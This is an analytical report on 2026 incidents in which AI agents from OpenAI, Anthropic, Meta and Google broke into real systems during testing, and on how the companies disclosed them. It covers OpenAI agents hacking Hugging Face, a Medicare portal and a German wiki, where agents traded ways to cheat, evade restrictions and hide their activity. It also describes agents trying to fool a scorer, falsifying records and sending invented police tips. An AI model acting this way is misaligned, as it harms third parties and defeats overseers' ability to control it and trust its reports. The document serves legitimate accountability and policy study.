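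OpenAI also corrected its account. In July it described the second model as a more capable pre-release model. In August it described the same model as a research prototype, similar in scale to the released GPT-5.6 Sol, that it had never intended to release. Dubach notes that OpenAI added that its next flagship, Astra, was not involved. According to the technical report, a different model from Astra's family took part on 19 July in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Dubach argues, sensibly, that changing an account is not a failure if the company dates each correction.

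### The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research

The week after OpenAI came forward, METR publicly urged AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then invited METR in. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices over the following weeks. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits.

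OpenAI set an 18-day window for the investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators studied only about a week of it because virtually all their data dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) therefore gave the scope as 7 to 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the server. The May messages and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were out of scope.

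The agreement listed seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test contributed. The test did contribute. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The parties also agreed that the team would not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own inquiry was, or whether its planned remedies would work.

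Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In July OpenAI had said that its models were trying to solve the evaluation, and Fortune reported that the models were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to work out the answers, but thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

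The investigators first had access to about 80 selected transcripts, and soon to about 285. When they tried to trace messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, most of those agents were missing from this set, and OpenAI's check suggested that it covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. In mid-August OpenAI gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that they could verify. The final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

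OpenAI deserves credit for that, because a company that wanted a superficial review could have stopped after the first visit. The terms may also have encouraged OpenAI to provide more. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. If the transcripts had remained so incomplete, they would have said so in the published report.

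The final report has serious limits, most of which it describes. The team could not question the research model because OpenAI had locked it away. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. At least 96 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

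Critics objected most to the restrictions. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader called the team far too small and its scope far too narrow, and asked why nobody was investigating the agents' control of OpenAI's own cluster. Another wrote that, because OpenAI could redact the text, "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense". This reader wanted investigators to have access comparable to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted that access to be legally required when an incident is severe enough. Platformer also noted that the attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside METR's remit and that OpenAI had said little about it.

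The second reader's verdict goes too far. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they marked, and they published findings that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI. No law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, so without the report the public would probably have had only the companies' own accounts. Another commenter similarly called the report limited but much better than a first-party account alone.

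The complaint about scope is much stronger, because the excluded subjects matter most for judging OpenAI's incident response. Three separate groups of staff missed the significance of what they saw, and the only published account of how that happened is OpenAI's. None of the seven questions covers the decision of 27 June, even though it falls inside the 18-day window. Outsiders have not checked the new 30-minute rule either.

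Wijk and colleagues also say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry. However, OpenAI's researchers, who spoke freely to invited investigators, might be more guarded with officials who could recommend a penalty. That risk would be a reason to keep the investigator separate from whoever imposes fines, but only a weak reason to let the company choose the questions.

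## What Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed about break-ins during testing

Two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its test records for similar break-ins. By the next day it had found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins of the same kind. All of them happened in exercises from Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv that measures how well AI models can hack.

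In these "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The test machines should have had no internet access, but they did. The models targeted real organisations, mostly with simple methods such as guessing weak passwords or using publicly exposed credentials. Some stopped once they recognised a real target, while others continued.

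| | Break-in | Company knew | Victims told | Public told | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach | 30 July | Its own review, begun after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Records it gathered for an outside review |
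| Meta, one company | No date given | Probably late July | No date given | 5 August | A report in The Information |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | Late July | No date given | 18 September | Questions from the Wall Street Journal |

### Anthropic's three incidents, and a fourth

Of the three companies, Anthropic gave the fullest chronology. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It found the break-ins on 24 July, in six of 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations, but could reach only two of them before publishing.

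Neither of those two had noticed an intruder, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for a long time. This makes its disclosure better evidence of good faith than OpenAI's first statement in July, which came after Hugging Face had announced the attack.

Anthropic published its first account within a week, but that account was incomplete and more favourable to the company than its later disclosures. In July, it wrote that in the most serious case the model had extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which apparently believed they were in a simulation. After longer study, it found that the models had leaned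 towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and it said it regretted making such strong claims.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records, which staff found while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, the evaluator that had helped investigate OpenAI's agents. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected further credentials and viewed one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

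CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic found the fourth break-in in August and disclosed it on 9 September. Anthropic therefore probably knew about it on 31 August, when it published a long post that mentioned only the first three. On 2 September Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to complain that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could affirm that there were only three. Anthropic may have wanted to finish its wider search or reach the victim first, and either would be a decent reason for a short delay. But no rule limited the delay, and Anthropic did not publish the date it found the break-in.

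### Meta and Google

Meta said much less. On 5 August Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta confirmed a break-in the same day. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and acknowledged that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". It is unclear when the break-in happened, when Meta learned of it, and whether or when it told the victim.

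Meta also said that the incident did not involve a sophisticated attack or an escape from a sealed test environment. That describes how the model got in and doesn't contradict the report that the model changed the victim's systems, which would matter more to the victim.

Irregular alerted Google to the break-ins at the end of July, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Google did not disclose them until the newspaper asked, about seven weeks later. It argued that the break-ins had not warranted public disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared the episode to a bug bounty. Google said its Gemini model stopped in each case after identifying the systems as real.

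The strongest point in Google's favour is that it told the three companies that were hacked. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes its security vice-president, Heather Adkins, as saying that "we ensured the three entities were made aware". Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports a spokesperson's statement that Google had also notified authorities, but does not name the authorities. Notifying them and the companies without telling the public can be reasonable when an incident is minor.

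The comparison with a bug bounty is poor, though, because a company that runs a bounty invites strangers to test its systems, and none of these three had invited Google. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, objected that the models were carrying out real attacks outside the limits of their task, whatever damage they did. Google also judged for itself whether it had caused harm.

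Google's silence did not break its 2023 commitments to the White House, which did not require companies to disclose incidents. If a law like New York's had covered the event, with a 72-hour deadline counted from Irregular's alert, Google would have had to report it to a regulator by early August. That was more than six weeks before the newspaper called, though the public might still not have heard about it.

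### Who owed the victims notice

When a contractor runs the test, at least two companies could report a break-in. The developer owns the model and can read what it did. The contractor sets up the machines, may hold the network logs, and may know that the same fault affected other customers.

No American law on incidents like these clearly assigns the job to either. State data-breach laws generally leave notification to the holder of the data, here the victim, which can't warn its customers about an intruder it hasn't noticed. If the bulk user data in Anthropic's case was personal, the victim's legal duty to notify would in practice have depended on Anthropic telling it about the break-in, which Anthropic had no clear legal duty to do.

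A contract between developer and contractor can settle which of them tells the victim about a break-in. But the victim is not a party to the contract and would have trouble enforcing it, and neither Irregular nor any of the three developers appears to have published such a clause. Anthropic found its own break-ins and told both Irregular and the victims, while Google heard from Irregular and then told its victims. Leaving notification to the developer is sensible if it acts quickly. If it doesn't, a contractor that knows of the break-in must choose between waiting and telling the victim without the developer's approval. A safer rule would make both responsible until one of them has confirmed that the victim knows.

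Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and its partner and wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own expectations of how the tests would run. That account is closer to Anthropic's version than to Meta's.

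Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that the Google break-ins had the same cause as the others, and that the company had notified all relevant labs in late July and fixed all known issues on its side weeks earlier. The spokesperson added that Irregular was working on best practices for running such tests safely. The shared cause is an argument for a duty on contractors, because one faulty setup had put at least three developers' models on the open internet and no single developer could see that the others were affected.

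Casar also asked Anthropic whether anybody there or at Irregular had seen unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. Anthropic had already written that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or logs more thoroughly, but it had not said whose job that was.

### Anthropic's post of 31 August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the company's first disclosure, describes what it had changed. The post gives no calendar dates for its promises.

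| Subject | Done by 31 August | Promised without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | Paused and restarted them, with a tool that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person; moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation | Correct the remaining misconfigurations |
| Outside testers | Asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices | Similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, "soon" |
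| Training | Paused higher-risk environments and resumed most training | An updated monitoring tool for some of those still paused, "soon" |
| Employees' use of models | Extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other uses of agents inside the company | Controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker protection |
| Explaining the incidents | Published preliminary findings | Results of its own analysis and more about METR's review, "in the coming weeks" |

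The post also describes a company-wide security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It began in April, before Anthropic knew about any of the break-ins, so it doesn't count as a response to them. Anthropic discloses this timing and concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran.

Anthropic set no date for its promised analysis but published a detailed assessment nine days later. By then it had also signed an eight-week agreement with METR, with an option to extend. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI set for its outside investigators.

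The only promise with a deadline came in the July post, when Anthropic said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of one break-in "within the next week". In September it wrote that it was releasing the transcript. This may have been the first release, since Casar's letter of 2 September complained that Anthropic was withholding its logs. If so, the transcript came about a month late.

Anthropic's practices for outside testers are more specific than anything in the White House text. Testers should verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and state which targets are in scope. They should also monitor each run and stop it if the model leaves that scope. An auditor could check most of this from records, although Anthropic does not mention an outside auditor. The practices cover alerting a person and ending the exercise, but not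 who should then contact the victim.

### What silence elsewhere shows

A break-in becomes public only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. In these cases, Hugging Face noticed an intruder and OpenAI came forward. That led Anthropic to look for break-ins, and it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then told the other developers in late July, probably as a result. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Google's three victims might still not know that their systems had been broken into.

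A developer with no incidents on record may have run its tests safely, never searched its transcripts, searched them badly, or found an incident and kept it private. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and still missed an incident. Google kept what it had found private until September. CNA reports that OpenAI also chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki until Reuters made the episode public.

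After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since made disclosures too, but the cases share a contractor and a fault, so they are better evidence about Irregular's test environments than about the industry's. Based on press coverage, Irregular has apparently not published a list of the labs it notified, so outsiders can't tell whether any have stayed silent.

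For the same reason, nobody can rank the companies by these numbers without making the one that searched hardest look the most dangerous. Anthropic has the most incidents in the table, but it also published the size of its search and looked a second time. Meta and Google disclosed no comparable figures.

### Whether punishing candour teaches silence

These cases could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic volunteered its incidents and got hostile headlines and a demand from Congress for its logs, while Google said nothing and avoided such attention for seven weeks. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint. A developer that tells a victim about a break-in may therefore give it grounds to file one. The safest course for a company may be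 never to search old transcripts, since it can't be blamed for hiding what it doesn't know. If enough companies reason this way, the public learns less and other developers lose the kind of warning that led Anthropic to search its records.

The argument is serious, but it conflates several kinds of punishment. Compensating a victim is a consequence of the break-in itself, and the victim's loss is the same whether the developer or a reporter reveals it. In his letter, Casar mostly pressed Anthropic on what it had left out. Meta said little, but Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) still wrote to it in August, calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for evaluations of frontier models.

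Anthropic also said more after the criticism. Within a month of Casar's first letter, on 10 August, it had disclosed a fourth incident and given a less flattering account of the first three. But this is only one company, and it may have planned to do so anyway. Google's silence is also inconclusive, because outsiders can't tell whether it feared criticism or sincerely believed the incident was trivial.

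Penalties may do the most to discourage companies from searching for incidents. If a penalty applies only to incidents a company knows about, the company has a reason not to look. Even a law that requires reporting can have this effect if the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. A duty to review test records would remove most of that incentive, especially if the law were more lenient toward companies that found an incident late but reported it promptly than toward those that failed to look.

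## OpenAI's late notice to Australia about the Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI began searching its older records for other organisations its agents had affected. It found that in June an agent had broken into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew this by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify the authorities, The Straits Times reported.

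### The break-in, and how many sites it involved

The agent was working on an ordinary research question about how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI was running an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs.

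The model found a way to run commands on the portal's server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own, according to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and Australian officials said the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

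Press reports give the number of sites as three, four or six, mostly because they count different things. OpenAI named four organisations in its apology of 29 September. Besides the Medicare portal, its agents had queried a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, which returned configuration data and logs. They had also used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information was public. They failed to get past the access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and the statistics they downloaded there appear to have been public.

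Reuters counted all four sites in OpenAI's apology. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a digest of other outlets' reports, gives three, probably because it leaves out the institute. On 2 October OpenAI told New South Wales that agents had also taken non-public historical data on bushfires from a state website. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) called this the sixth Australian government site to receive a notice. Six is the number of sites notified, and some of them may have lost no private data. The Medicare portal is the only one of the four sites in the apology where OpenAI described an agent running commands on the server.

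### Eighty-three days

Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal. In the United States it is still 18 June. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in internally. |
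| Early September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails the public mailbox at Services Australia. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff see the email in a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and takes the portal offline. |
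| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in. |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it. |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes its apology. |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to a parliamentary inquiry. |

OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after its agent's actions on Australian time. The count comes to 84 only if it starts from the American date, 18 June. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days before telling Australia.

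New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the company learns of an incident. A similar deadline would have affected only those 29 days. Counted from 12 August, it would have ended on 15 August.

The starting date is uncertain. OpenAI has said only that its review identified the activity in "mid-August", while the documents show that its security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. Neither date shows when the review first flagged the run, or when anyone with the authority to notify Australia learned of it. If software flagged the run in July and a person confirmed it in August, a regulator and the company could argue about which date counted.

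OpenAI deserves some credit for reviewing its records. The review covers 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data going back to November 2025. AI systems flag suspicious activity, such as changes to websites or access to credentials, and people examine it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, the review was costing more than $500,000 a day in early October, and OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations. A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent got in. The cost is OpenAI's own figure, but even a much smaller search would be more than the law seems to have required. Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the intruder, so OpenAI could probably have kept the Medicare break-in to itself.

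### Why the email failed

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia as if it were a researcher reporting a flaw in somebody else's website. In an email to the address the agency keeps for such reports, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". But the model had already used the flaw, so the agency needed to find out whether it had taken anything or left anything behind, as well as repair the flaw.

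The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed them, but nineteen days later, in its public apology, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Before the apology, officials repeated the email's claim in a written briefing for Gallagher that described the incident as "low impact". An agency that believes no credentials were accessed has little reason to change them. OpenAI may have learned more after it sent the email, which would be a reasonable excuse, but neither statement explains the change.

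The agency's own handling added to the delay. It checked the mailbox once a day, so nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed. The Signals Directorate heard on the fifth day and the prime minister's office on the ninth. Some of that delay is Australia's fault, and the government has since promised to clarify how its agencies report and escalate incidents. But OpenAI had better ways to reach the government than a public mailbox, since it had staff in Australia, whom the Signals Directorate contacted on 16 September, and its chief executive had just met the deputy prime minister.

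Marles, Australia's second most senior minister, said that Altman did not mention the break-in at the government's website when they met. Kwon testified that Altman did not know about it, although others in the company did. If so, staff had known for about three weeks by then without telling him. Kwon agreed that the way people inside OpenAI learned of the incident "could have been much better". OpenAI had the same problem before the Hugging Face attack, when separate groups of staff each had only part of the information.

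Kwon said the delay happened because OpenAI had no rule to follow. As the company learned about the Australian sites, he said, "we were trying to come up with a standard to apply". A standard would have settled how sure the company had to be before writing, which office to notify first, and what evidence to send. OpenAI was deciding these things while Services Australia's server was still vulnerable. Kwon added that a law could supply the standard.

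It was reasonable for OpenAI to take some time before notifying Australia, but the reasons for doing so don't explain a 29-day delay. A search of 50 petabytes produces false alarms, and an agency that receives too many will stop reading them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some governments want a deep analysis before anyone contacts them and others want to know at once. But when OpenAI found the New South Wales bushfire case on 29 September, it reviewed the case for 48 hours and told both the state and the Signals Directorate within three days of the discovery. By then it faced a public scandal but no new legal requirement, so it could probably have moved that fast in August.

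### The German website

OpenAI handled another incident from the same spring even less openly. In May its agents took over part of DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board. They traded ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. The two researchers who uncovered this found more than 15,000 edits, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. An AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), gives about 18,000 messages.

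Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of runaway agents. About half the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that a volunteer moderator had already begun deleting the pages in June, and that agents responded by making backup pages.

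Reuters published the story on 4 September, citing people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report, and it disputed that the agents had been hacking.

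OpenAI is right that an incident report need not cover every other incident, but that doesn't explain why it published nothing separately. The argument over the word "hacking" also does little to help a moderator with thousands of unwanted pages to delete. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever contacted the people who run the site.

OpenAI did send an incident report to the European Commission, which was investigating, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He did not say when the report arrived. If OpenAI filed it before 4 September, a regulator with new powers over AI companies had been told what the public had not. If OpenAI filed it later, it was probably reacting to the press.

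OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal for at least three weeks when the article appeared, and it emailed Australia six days later. The publicity may have led OpenAI to send the email sooner, though the sources don't establish that.

### What OpenAI promised afterwards

By 18 September, OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents overseas, and the press was reporting its targets for future disclosures. An official in Gallagher's office summarised the targets in an email, saying OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those that needed a minor investigation within 12. Unusually, these are specific deadlines, but they are for telling the public rather than the victim, and OpenAI decides when an incident is ready. If the 12 business days had run from 12 August, the Medicare break-in would have been public by 28 August.

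The Australian government was not pressing for public disclosure. The chief information security officer of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. His agency had a reasonable argument for wanting time to repair the portal and check its logs. Little of the 14-day gap between the email and Albanese's announcement can therefore be attributed to OpenAI.

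In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help Australia develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents. It also pledged tighter network restrictions, more monitoring, technical help for the affected agencies and an Australian task force with independent experts. At the hearing a week later, Kwon promised that OpenAI would tell further victims "promptly and directly", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). He also said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

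Nine days after that, OpenAI described a more cautious practice to Singapore. On 13 October K. Shanmugam, the country's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately so that governments could follow events in real time. Lehane replied on 15 October, saying in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". He gave no deadline and said the company was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

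Kwon's version, in which OpenAI informs people on partial information, is hard to reconcile with Lehane's, in which it can wait until it is confident. Under Lehane's version, OpenAI can again spend four weeks becoming confident and then notify the victim the same afternoon without breaking its promise. OpenAI's blog post on the review is closer to Kwon's version. In a passage quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI writes, "We err on the side of notification", even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

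Lehane also said that OpenAI lets the organisations it finds in its review decide whether to be named, and otherwise publishes a general account. That is fair to a small business that doesn't want to publicise a weak server, but it also means that outsiders can't ask most of the 100 or more organisations how long they waited to be notified.

### Anthropic, and support for a law

Anthropic faced the same inquiry. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used Claude models against those systems, because Anthropic keeps no data from some customers. Even under a reporting duty, a company could not report misuse by such customers unless someone else noticed it.

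Three days after the hearing, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had, during a test, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Kwon and David Masters, Anthropic's policy head for Australia and New Zealand, backed mandatory disclosure at the hearing. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted things from Australia, including approval for large data centres where they would be the main buyers of computing power. Having backed mandatory disclosure, they will find it awkward to oppose a bill that requires it.

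Anthropic had signed an agreement with Singapore's government by the time it opened an office there in October. The agreement covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but gives Singapore no early access to unreleased models. The Straits Times reported no deadline for notifying the government of incidents, so for now the arrangement looks like a channel for discussion.

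### What Australia has decided

The government set up a task force on the day Albanese announced the break-in. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, citing Australia's ABC, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right address. He said OpenAI's had not met these standards. On 12 October the parliamentary committee sent Albanese early advice. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia.

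On 10 November, Albanese published 18 recommendations from the government's rapid review and accepted all of them, but did not publish the review's findings. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and news outlets ran headlines saying Australia would require it. But Recommendation 3, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents by agents, among other things. The government could consider mandatory reporting, drop it, and still have accepted the recommendation in full, although Albanese's public statements would make that embarrassing.

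| Measure | Position after 10 November |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting of AI incidents | Albanese has promised it; the recommendation is to consider it |
| Length of the reporting deadline | Not set |
| AI safety regulator with penalties | Announced, but it does not yet exist |
| Protection for companies and others who report incidents and near-misses | Under exploration |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | One option under consideration |
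| Independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks | Among six obligations the government will consider |
| Legislation | Planned for 2027 |

The regulator is the most definite proposal. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, quotes Albanese as saying it would be able to "enforce significant penalties". According to HeadTopics, he also said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government.

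The criminal offence is much less certain, although some reports treated it as settled. Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, an offence for a developer whose model does harm and who "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", or both. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under a reasonable-steps offence, liability would depend mainly on the developer's precautions, so a company could not escape it by showing that it never told the agent to break in.

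Existing law has not been tested much. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, and officials had earlier told the ABC that a breach by OpenAI was unlikely. But the Australian Federal Police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the heads of AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt.

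Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore protections modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that a company shares about a cyber incident. Such protections could keep the threat of prosecution from discouraging reports. The parliamentary committee took up the same idea in its final report, released by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

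The report makes 46 recommendations, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). They include clear deadlines for reporting incidents, active monitoring of risks, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". Regulators could not use a company's compulsory report to penalise it, but they could investigate independently and penalise it for what they found. This protection would remove one reason for a company to stay silent without excusing the break-in. It would do less if a company preferred not to search its records, and the monitoring duty and embedded evaluators would matter more in that case.

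Labs that train their models abroad, as OpenAI did here, could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, if other governments, including the American one, let their institutes do the work. The committee's report does not itself change the law. In September the government planned to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. By November it had pushed the introduction back to 2027, and on 2 December Piper Alderman described the reforms as awaiting further legislative and regulatory steps.

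## Promises to pause development

A reporting law of the kind Australia is planning applies after a model has done something wrong. Developers have also made pause commitments, which are promises to act earlier by stopping work on a model that becomes more dangerous than their safeguards can handle. Keeping such a promise puts a company at a much greater disadvantage than reporting an incident does, because its rivals can carry on while it waits. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, though not always because a written commitment required it.

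### The wording of three commitments

Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made the broadest promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless it took enough precautions. If no precautions can keep the risk below those thresholds, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government repeated this last commitment in its press release.

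The Seoul promise has no exception for what rivals do, but it gives companies discretion in other ways. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has reached them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

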